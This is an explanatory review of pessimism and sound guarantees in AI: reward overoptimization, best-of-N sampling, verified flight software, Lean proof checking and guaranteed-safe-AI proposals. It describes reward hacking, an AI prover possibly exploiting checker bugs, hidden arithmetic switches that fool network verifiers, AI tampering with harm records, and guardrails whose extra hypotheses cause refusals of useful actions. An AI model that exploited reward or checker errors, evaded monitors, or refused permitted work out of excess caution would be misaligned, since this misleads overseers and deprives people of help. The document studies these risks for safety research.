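More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, suppose that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can mention at most 2M different answers, and the learner knows nothing about the others. Even if it could identify the best of those 2M answers, its average gain over the original model would be at most

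σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

A separate argument shows that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain at most σ√(2K). With 1,000 comparisons, the first limit is 3.9σ, and reaching it requires a divergence of at least 7.6. With a million comparisons, the first limit is 38% higher, at 5.4σ, and the required divergence rises to at least 14.5.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores. The ceiling on gains applies to every learner that uses the comparisons, so pessimism can keep a policy from losing its gains but can't raise the ceiling.

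### Ensembles and other cautious rewards

The most direct form of pessimism is to train several reward models and lower the reward for answers that they score differently. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main tests of this idea. Coste and colleagues compared three rules: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are pessimistic, reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but the models in them shared some errors, so overoptimization continued. The lowest score could do worse than the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

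Taking the lowest score from several reward models doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose five models all overrate long answers by 2 points, and each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the lowest score reduces the ratings of long and short answers alike by 1.16 points on average, so long answers keep their 2-point advantage. Adding more models with the same bias doesn't change this.

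Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are versions of one formula. Let an adversary shift weight toward the models that give low scores, and charge it β times the KL divergence between its weights and equal ones. The worst average it can produce is

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r runs over the models' scores. As β grows, this approaches the average score, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

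Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6. With β at 1, the formula gives 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.24. With β at 0.1, the formula gives −0.84 and the variance rule gives −2.96. The variance rule can therefore fall far below the lowest score any model gave, which is the worst case it is meant to approximate. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, which have too few scores to estimate anything more detailed. They propose setting β to the strength of the ordinary KL penalty, which would leave one less setting to tune, but they did not test this in training.

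Developers can also build caution into the reward model or the training objective. Hahami and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. One fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic, and the other makes the policy's objective pessimistic.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the shared errors. A reward model may learn that people prefer long answers when they prefer informative ones. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short internal description. Training favors descriptions that predict people's choices and penalizes those that retain other information about the answer.

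Miao and colleagues also found that answers that exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in this compressed internal description, so they penalize distance from the original model's answers. They measure distance relative to how much ordinary answers vary in each direction, so a shift of 3 counts as 3 where they vary by 1, but as 30 where they vary by 0.1. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within the space of descriptions. With GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM gave better results than a standard reward model, and adding the distance penalty improved them further. The method will miss an exploit that looks ordinary in the compressed description, and it may penalize a good answer for being unusual.

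### More samples, worse answers

*Best-of-N sampling* improves answers without further training. The language model writes N answers, and a reward model picks the one to return. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding one that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and the reward model scores these 0.9. Another 0.1% are wrong but score 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. If the highest-scoring sample is chosen, accuracy is 10% with one sample and 95% with 50, because 50 samples probably include a correct answer and no overrated one. Accuracy drops to 37% with 1,000 samples and below 0.1% with 8,192.

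Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with the same two effects. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the original model's answers. Let C be the average, over the answers of a good comparison policy, of how many times more likely that policy is to give the answer than the original model is. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards of at most 1, best-of-N loses at most

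C/N + ε√N

compared with the good policy. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. They also construct cases where the loss really does grow like ε√N.

Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, gives each answer a weight of

max(0, r̂ − λ)/β,

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is a number chosen so that the weights average 1. The algorithm goes through a batch of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This approximates the policy that maximizes the average score minus β/2 times the χ² divergence from the original model, the same measure of distance that appears in CQL.

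In the example, setting β to 0.05 gives correct answers a weight of 9.9 and the overrated answer a weight of 11.9. The overrated answer is still about 100 times rarer, so the algorithm returns a correct answer 98.8% of the time, however many samples it draws. But if β is 1, ordinary wrong answers keep most of their weight and accuracy is only 18%. If β is 0.00005, only the overrated answer has any weight, and accuracy falls to zero with enough samples.

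With the best β, the pessimistic method's loss is at most of order ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general by more than a constant factor. For Best-of-N, even with the best N, the loss is only guaranteed to be at most of order (Cε²)^(1/3). If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the two bounds are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. For a fixed β, the pessimistic method's bound also holds for every sufficiently large N. Accuracy may still decline as N grows, but not below the level the bound guarantees.

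They tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, with Phi-3-Mini as the language model and four reward models of increasing size. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the original model, with inference-time pessimism first and best-of-N second. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced mathematics (MATH) |
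|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error ranges overlap in all except one, school mathematics with the weakest reward model. There, pessimism mainly prevented a loss, and accuracy stayed about the same as the original model's. The comparisons also favor pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but fixed N at 8,192, where best-of-N may already have passed its peak. They suggest that the differences are small because answers were marked only as right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case.

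### When the penalty is too strong

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for disagreement among the models to NEUBAY and varied the penalty's strength. The averages for the robotic hand and the mazes leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Penalty strength | 12 running and hopping tasks | 9 tasks with narrower data | 3 robotic-hand tasks | 4 maze tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
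| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

These figures probably overstate the harm, because the researchers had tuned the other settings with no penalty. The averages also hide large gains on some tasks. With a suitable penalty, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopping task and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a robotic-hand task, though the two tasks needed different penalty strengths. UNIQ was similarly sensitive in its single-run tests, where raising κ from 0 to 1 increased the score on one hopping task from 45.4 to 54.9 but reduced it on another from 58.1 to 13.7.

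Data quality explains part of this. Heavy penalties significantly reduced NEUBAY's performance on six of eight low-quality datasets but hardly affected it on running and hopping data that included expert behavior. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's scores fell on two tasks as random actions replaced expert ones in the data. Some decline is inevitable with worse data, but CQL also pulls the policy toward the actions in the data, which helps only if those actions are good.

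Pessimism also tended to perform better where the data covered a narrow range of behavior. Ni and colleagues' method was among the best on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. They recommend their method where a system can safely adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

It is hard to choose the strength of the pessimism when the learner cannot experiment. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real test environment. This is common in the field, including for the pessimistic methods they compared. However, a hospital that could test twenty treatment policies on patients and keep the best would have much less need for offline learning. Upadhyay instead chose κ from held-out records, which avoids new experiments but relies on estimates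 of how well an untried policy would perform.

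## Systems in use that rely on sound checks

Engineers have relied on sound bounds in working systems for more than twenty years, mostly to check ordinary software and, more recently, mathematical proofs. Attempts to use them to check a neural network that steers an aircraft have so far produced only prototypes.

### Astrée and Airbus flight control

Astrée is a tool that analyzes C programs by abstract interpretation. A team that included Patrick and Radhia Cousot began building it in 2001. It is designed to prove that a program has no *run-time errors*, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large for the machine to store. Astrée computes a range for each variable and raises an alarm wherever a value in these ranges would cause an error. Because the ranges are over-approximations, some alarms are false.

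According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis of the 132,000-line program took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus used an extended version of Astrée on the A380's software at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft first flew. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, says that Airbus has continued to use it for several series of aircraft.

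Two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe in *Astrée* how they analyzed another control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used calculation, for which Astrée's ranges grew at least 200-fold. Astrée's developers added an option to widen ranges less often, which cut the alarms to 327. The engineers then set Astrée to analyze each case of an interpolation function separately, which left 11.

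At least one of the 11 alarms pointed to a real fault. The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough, then read both again and divided by their sum, which could have become zero in the meantime. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

The proof covers only run-time errors, so a program that passes could still steer the aircraft badly. It also assumes that sensor readings stay within the ranges the engineers specify.

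### Bounds fitted to one family of programs

A general-purpose analyzer can be sound and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of operations, a program with 100,000 operations produces 1,000 false alarms, and an engineer has to investigate each one. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes starting with an analyzer that raised 1,200 false alarms on the 132,000-line program. The program had run for ten years without a run-time error, so the researchers treated every alarm as a sign of a loose bound, traced its cause and tightened the analysis. This left 11 alarms, or three on some versions of the program.

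The method worked because the programs were so alike. Software generates most of their code from control diagrams. Each program repeats one loop that reads inputs, computes outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The programs don't use recursion or request memory while running, and they contain many *digital filters*, which smooth a signal by combining recent inputs and outputs.

In one filter on the École Normale Supérieure's page, each output is 1.5 times the previous output minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus a contribution from the inputs. If both earlier outputs lie in [−r, r], interval arithmetic allows the next one to reach 2.2r even without any input. The interval therefore more than doubles at every tick, and Astrée would raise a false alarm. But let x and y be the last two outputs, and consider

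q = x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y².

Without input, the next pair of outputs is (1.5x − 0.7y, x), for which the formula gives exactly 0.7q. The pair therefore moves onto ever smaller ellipses, and with bounded inputs it stays within a fixed ellipse. Astrée can use ellipses as bounds and proves that this filter's output stays within ±1327.05, even with rounding errors.

Astrée also tracks relations between pairs of variables, such as an upper limit on x − y. Doing this for all 10,000 variables together would take too long, so Astrée tracks them in groups of about four. Of 2,600 groups in the main program, only 400 made the analysis more precise. Reusing the list of those 400 groups in later runs reduced the time from 100 minutes to 40.

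Astrée is less precise on programs outside the family it was designed for. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can bring back too many false alarms for engineers to handle, and the tool's developers then have to adapt it. *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency ANR, reports on AstréeA, a version for software that runs several tasks at once. After four years of work, AstréeA could analyze a 1.6-million-line Airbus program, but it still raised many alarms. Astrée's developers adapted the bound to the programs being checked, whereas certified training adjusts the network so that the bound works well on it.

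### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in lookup tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, while a proposed replacement of 45 small neural networks needs about 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) found that neural networks performed as well as the tables in simulation.

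Katz and colleagues verified these networks in 2017, but their proofs concern single pieces of advice. They don't show that the aircraft avoid each other, which depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked for collisions directly by working backward. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks could receive only finitely many inputs. They divided all near-collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude) into small regions and computed which situations one second earlier could have led to each region. They then ran the networks on the rounded situations to find which would produce the advice needed to reach that region. They repeated this until no earlier situations remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the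 distance at which an encounter begins.

The search found encounters that end in a collision, some of them with the original networks and no rounding. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight, so these failures occurred even under favorable conditions. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they proved the rounded system safe.

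The ACAS Xu networks that verification researchers have studied for almost a decade appear to be a prototype that never entered service. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) states that ACAS Xu relies on certified lookup tables in operation, and describes neural networks only as a proposal. It offers a way to compress the tables exactly, which avoids the networks' approximation errors. The most useful result about the networks' safety is a proof that they can fail.

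### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration have both published initial guidance on certifying learned components. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA's objectives are for developers to give numerical limits on how well a model generalizes, verify the model against formal requirements, and show that it behaves stably across its whole operating range, including rare cases. Testing alone can't achieve this.

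*Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* calls formal verification a promising way to comply. But this is guidance about future certification and doesn't mean regulators have approved a network because of a formal proof. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted some learned components, such as a classifier of runway signs, into existing certification processes up to the middle of aviation's five criticality levels. More critical functions need new methods.

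### Overriding an untrusted controller

A *runtime shield* is a simple, verified monitor that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to a situation with no safe way out. The controller itself then does not need to be verified.

Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared or more, so it can stop within 40 meters. Once a second, the shield checks whether the car would still have room to stop after the controller's proposed action. If the controller proposes to hold its speed 70 meters from a wall, the car will be 50 meters away at the next check, so the shield allows it. If the controller proposes the same at 55 meters, only 35 would remain, so the shield brakes instead. The car starts with enough room to stop and the shield preserves this at every step, so by induction the car never hits the wall. The proof holds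 for any controller, including a neural network of any size.

The proof depends on how strongly the car can brake. If ice halves the braking force, the car needs 80 meters to stop instead of 40, and the guarantee fails. A designer can assume icy roads from the start, but the shield will then brake 40 meters earlier than necessary on a dry road.

A *Safety Net* applies a similar idea to collision avoidance. A neural network gives most advice, and a small lookup table overrides it wherever the network is known to be wrong. In an earlier version, researchers divided part of ACAS Xu's input range into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. They stored the table's advice for every box where they couldn't prove agreement. A looser bound would therefore have enlarged the stored table without making the system less safe.

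Christensen and colleagues instead ran the network on every point of the table's grid and stored the points it got wrong. They tested this combined system, the Safety Net, on simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. The best networks were right on at least 97% of points, and the Safety Net was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. The full tables can be up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they compressed, so this too is a prototype. It also guarantees only that its advice matches the original table at the grid points, so it repeats any bad advice the table gives there.

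### Proof checkers as filters

In mathematics, a sound check can make the output of an unreliable AI system fully usable. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof, regardless of how the author found it. Lean's website also describes a use in ordinary software, where Amazon Web Services proves security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. The proofs cover a model of Cedar written in Lean, and the company tests whether the production code behaves the same way.

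The most prominent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by reading. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

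1. Experts had vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes to verify it, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

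A kernel can itself have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI prover might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem.

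These checkers are sound but not complete, so they can refuse valid proofs. An older version of con-leche declined the Riemann proof because it didn't support one of the constructions used. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, then accepted all five once Sutherland raised the limit. Dealing with such refusals takes extra time, but they don't make the check worthless, as accepting an invalid proof would.

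### How far a sound checker adds capability

An AI prover that produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of producing at least one in 5,000 attempts, and a checker can pick it out. Without a checker, someone would have to find about five correct proofs among thousands of incorrect ones.

A sound proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so extra attempts can only help, provided that the checker has no bugs and the theorem is stated correctly. When a reward model picks the best of N samples instead, extra attempts can lower accuracy because the model overrates some wrong answers, a problem known as overoptimization.

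Soundness matters even more for long arguments. The exported Riemann proof contains about 1.5 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the whole proof would have only a 23% chance of being error-free.

But a checker can't supply ideas, so filtering a prover's attempts produces nothing if the prover has no chance of finding a proof. The checks establish that Claude's proof is correct, but they don't show how much Lean helped Claude find it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI also put its solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, fully into Lean. In both cases the mathematical ideas came from people and AI models, and the checker allowed everyone else to rely on the result almost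 at once. This makes AI more useful, and it is stronger evidence that soundness enables capability than anything from certified training, where a sound bound usually lowers accuracy.

People can also rely on a proof without understanding it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by computer within a day. His explanation for human readers, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

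### When deployed arithmetic breaks a proof

Lean's kernel checks the proof itself, but a neural network verifier usually checks an idealized network that uses exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that the network running on hardware can behave completely differently from the idealized one.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends on the precision and the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. A single neuron that computes this sum can therefore detect which arithmetic the machine uses. Szász and colleagues connected such neurons to a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

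Other switches respond to the order in which numbers are added, which can vary with the hardware, the software and even the number of images processed together. On one graphics processor, the same network was right on 98.11% of images when it processed them ten at a time and on 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

Careful rounding in the verifier doesn't guarantee that its bounds hold for the deployed network. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it. In that order, 32-bit interval arithmetic gives exactly 512. If the deployed machine starts with 16,777,216, rounding removes each added one and the result is 0, which is outside the verifier's interval. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval always contains the exact answer, but may not contain the deployed network's answer if the network performs the operations in a different order. The same problem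 affects CROWN and related methods.

The researchers tested ten verifier set-ups, including β-CROWN, on 100 images. Since the hidden switch could change every answer, a verifier that was sound for deployed networks should have certified none of them. All ten set-ups detected the easiest of the switches based on the order of addition, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest. None detected the switch based on precision either. The hardest switch never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, but the others did.

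An attacker has to build these switches deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter mainly when a case is close to the boundary. Even so, Ladner and colleagues had to rerun every counterexample in the 2026 verification competition with one fixed version of the software, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results elsewhere.

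One remedy is to make the deployed system deterministic and have the verifier use exactly the same precision, rounding and order of operations, so that interval bounds are also sound for the deployed network. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit. Szász and colleagues don't provide a verifier for either approach. If the order of operations can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

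Astrée shows that sound bounds on rounded arithmetic are possible for real programs. It analyzes C code using the rounding of the machine that will run it. The order of operations, which affects rounding, is much more predictable in flight-control code than on a graphics processor. A Safety Net must also be checked with the rounding of the aircraft's computer, because if the network's answers there differ from those in the check, it could make errors that the stored table doesn't cover.

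## Arguments for and against building advanced AI on worst-case guarantees

Astrée, Lean and runtime shields all check claims that someone can state precisely in advance. Some researchers want to extend such checks to AI systems that act in the open world and may become more intelligent than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence.

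### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that such a guarantee would need. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

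Proving that an action will injure nobody requires a world model, unlike proving robustness, which concerns only a network's inputs and outputs. In one of the paper's examples, an AI designs DNA sequences. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out dangerous pathogens, and the verifier checks that the risk from each sequence is below a set limit. Because the verifier checks the sequences the AI produces, the AI itself can remain a black box.

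Ideally, the world model is a sound over-approximation of the AI's effects, so that proving safety in the model also proves it in reality.

Not every method in this family is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1. They say a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier may not have covered every case but can put an upper limit on how much it has missed.

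### Why use sets of probability models?

Often nobody knows the probabilities that a world model needs, a situation called *Knightian uncertainty*. Suppose a delivery robot hits someone only if a person steps in front of it and its brakes fail. If people step out in 1% of encounters and the brakes independently fail one time in 1,000, the risk is one in 100,000 per encounter. But the 1% may be a guess, and people may step out more often once they learn that the robot usually stops.

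If the designer can only justify saying that people step out between 0% and 10% of the time, the worst-case risk is one in 10,000. That limit holds for every rate in the range, even if the rate changes daily. Treating all the rates as equally likely gives an average risk of one in 20,000, which is half the true risk if people step out 10% of the time.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modeling people with a set of possible behaviors. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. A set of possible behaviors can be simple, though, and the verifier can check that the system is safe under each of them.

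### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) present an idealized agent designed to avoid disasters that its designers can't describe. The agent assigns a prior probability to each of many world models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.

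Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person, choose the action. It is more likely to do this when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward, and always does so when every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is the prior probability of μ_E, Cohen and Hutter's theorem says that with probability at least

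1 − (1 − β)/w,

the agent never causes E for the first time. Only the mentor might.

The proof relies on μ and μ_E making identical predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. The chance that the probability of the true model, μ, ever drops to a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ, and because the ratio is fixed, the same is true of μ_E. The models the agent discards have a total probability below 1 − β, so it keeps μ_E while that model's probability is above 1 − β. Setting δ to (1 − β)/w gives the bound. While the agent keeps μ_E, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds something better or asks the mentor.

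The designers don't have to define E, but E must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The theorem also assumes that the true world is one of the models and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999999%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks for help falls toward zero. They give no limit on how long this takes and no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

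### A guardrail based on cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics for a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions. Each theory about the world assigns each action a probability of harm. Averaging these probabilities can be dangerous because the correct theory may be one of the few that predict harm.

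One method for independent data from a fixed distribution multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts and selects the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, this theory's harm estimate is provably never below the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

For other data, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories never falls below the true probability of harm.

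With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior, and α is smaller than that product. The theories ranked above it have a combined probability of at most 1, so the true theory's probability is then always more than α times theirs, and the guardrail considers it. If the true theory's prior is one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 0.00001. The guardrail then has to consider theories with a hundred-thousandth of the combined probability of those ranked above them.

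Bengio and colleagues tested this with simulated ten-armed slot machines that explode if a payout is too high. The test began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the average payouts. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The theorem's guarantee applies here only if α is below about 0.001, which requires the guardrail to consider very unlikely theories.

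Small risks can also add up. The agent still died often under a guardrail that used the true theory but allowed a 10% risk of death per action. Taking 25 actions at that risk would give a 93% chance of death.

### How extra hypotheses lead to more refusals

Suppose a system can take one of three actions and assigns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% to three hypotheses. Each action yields the listed reward if it does no harm and 0 otherwise.

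| Action | Reward if harmless | Harm under hypothesis 1 (70%) | Harm under hypothesis 2 (20%) | Harm under hypothesis 3 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 0.8 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| C | 1.0 | 1% | 60% | 1% |

The guardrail rejects any action whose highest harm estimate is above 10%. The pessimistic agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward.

| Hypotheses kept | Settings | Guardrail allows | Pessimistic agent chooses |
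|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | A, B and C | C |
| 1 and 2 | α = 0.15, β = 0.8 | A and B | B |
| 1, 2 and 3 | α = 0.05, β = 0.95 | A | A |

Adding a hypothesis can only raise the highest harm estimate and lower the worst-case reward. If the system also kept a fourth hypothesis that every action is certain to cause harm, the guardrail would reject all three actions and the agent would call its mentor.

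### When the world model is wrong

Both theorems fail if the truth isn't among the hypotheses. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can allow for its own errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Someone still has to justify the value of ε.

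Proponents also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that people could understand or check such a model. A better argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge the assumptions, and a monitor can switch to a backup controller when observations contradict them.

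### Specifying harm

A proof can also guarantee the wrong thing. In the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that safety depends on the whole social and technical system around an AI. He challenges supporters to write a specification that blocks unsafe outcomes in a biology lab without blocking valuable research.

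Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail when a capable AI optimizes against it, as reward models do when language models exploit their errors. Even a perfect proof about the substitute would not prevent this. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, warned that after decades of research, cryptographers still find mistakes in their proofs and definitions of security.

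Bengio and colleagues' guardrail needs no written definition of harm because it treats different interpretations of harm as different theories. It can also protect against an AI that tampers with the record of harm. Until an AI first does so, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both. If the correct theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the tampering. But the guardrail still needs data to learn about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work.

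Another response is to write narrower specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computer chips that provably work only in permitted places. Such guarantees could be valuable without a general definition of harm, but each addresses only one kind of danger.

Even a narrow physical guarantee may be hard to achieve. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce a provably unpickable lock by the end of 2026. The supporter who accepted the bet later estimated that the chance of success was below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

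### Loose bounds and stronger provers

Another objection in the same discussion is that interval bounds on a model as large as Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, would be too wide to prove anything. Steve Omohundro replied that provers can track the relationships between quantities and split the inputs into smaller ranges, and that advanced AI provers could find the true bounds. Bounding the large network may also be unnecessary. He would instead have the network write a smaller program or control policy with a proof of safety, and would not let it act in dangerous settings without such a proof.

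A stronger prover can bring a bound closer to the true worst case, as branch and bound does for small networks, but it can't improve the worst case itself. In the example with three hypotheses, the guardrail rejects B and C even though the harm estimates are exact. Allowing B and C safely requires evidence against hypotheses 2 and 3, or a justified assumption that rules them out.

Verifying a smaller program avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network, but the smaller program has to do the job well enough. For tasks that only a large network can currently do, such as open-ended conversation, requiring a proof could mean giving up much of the capability.

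### What caution costs

Refusing to act can also do harm. If a medical AI rejects a good treatment because one unlikely theory predicts disaster, the patient may die. A self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

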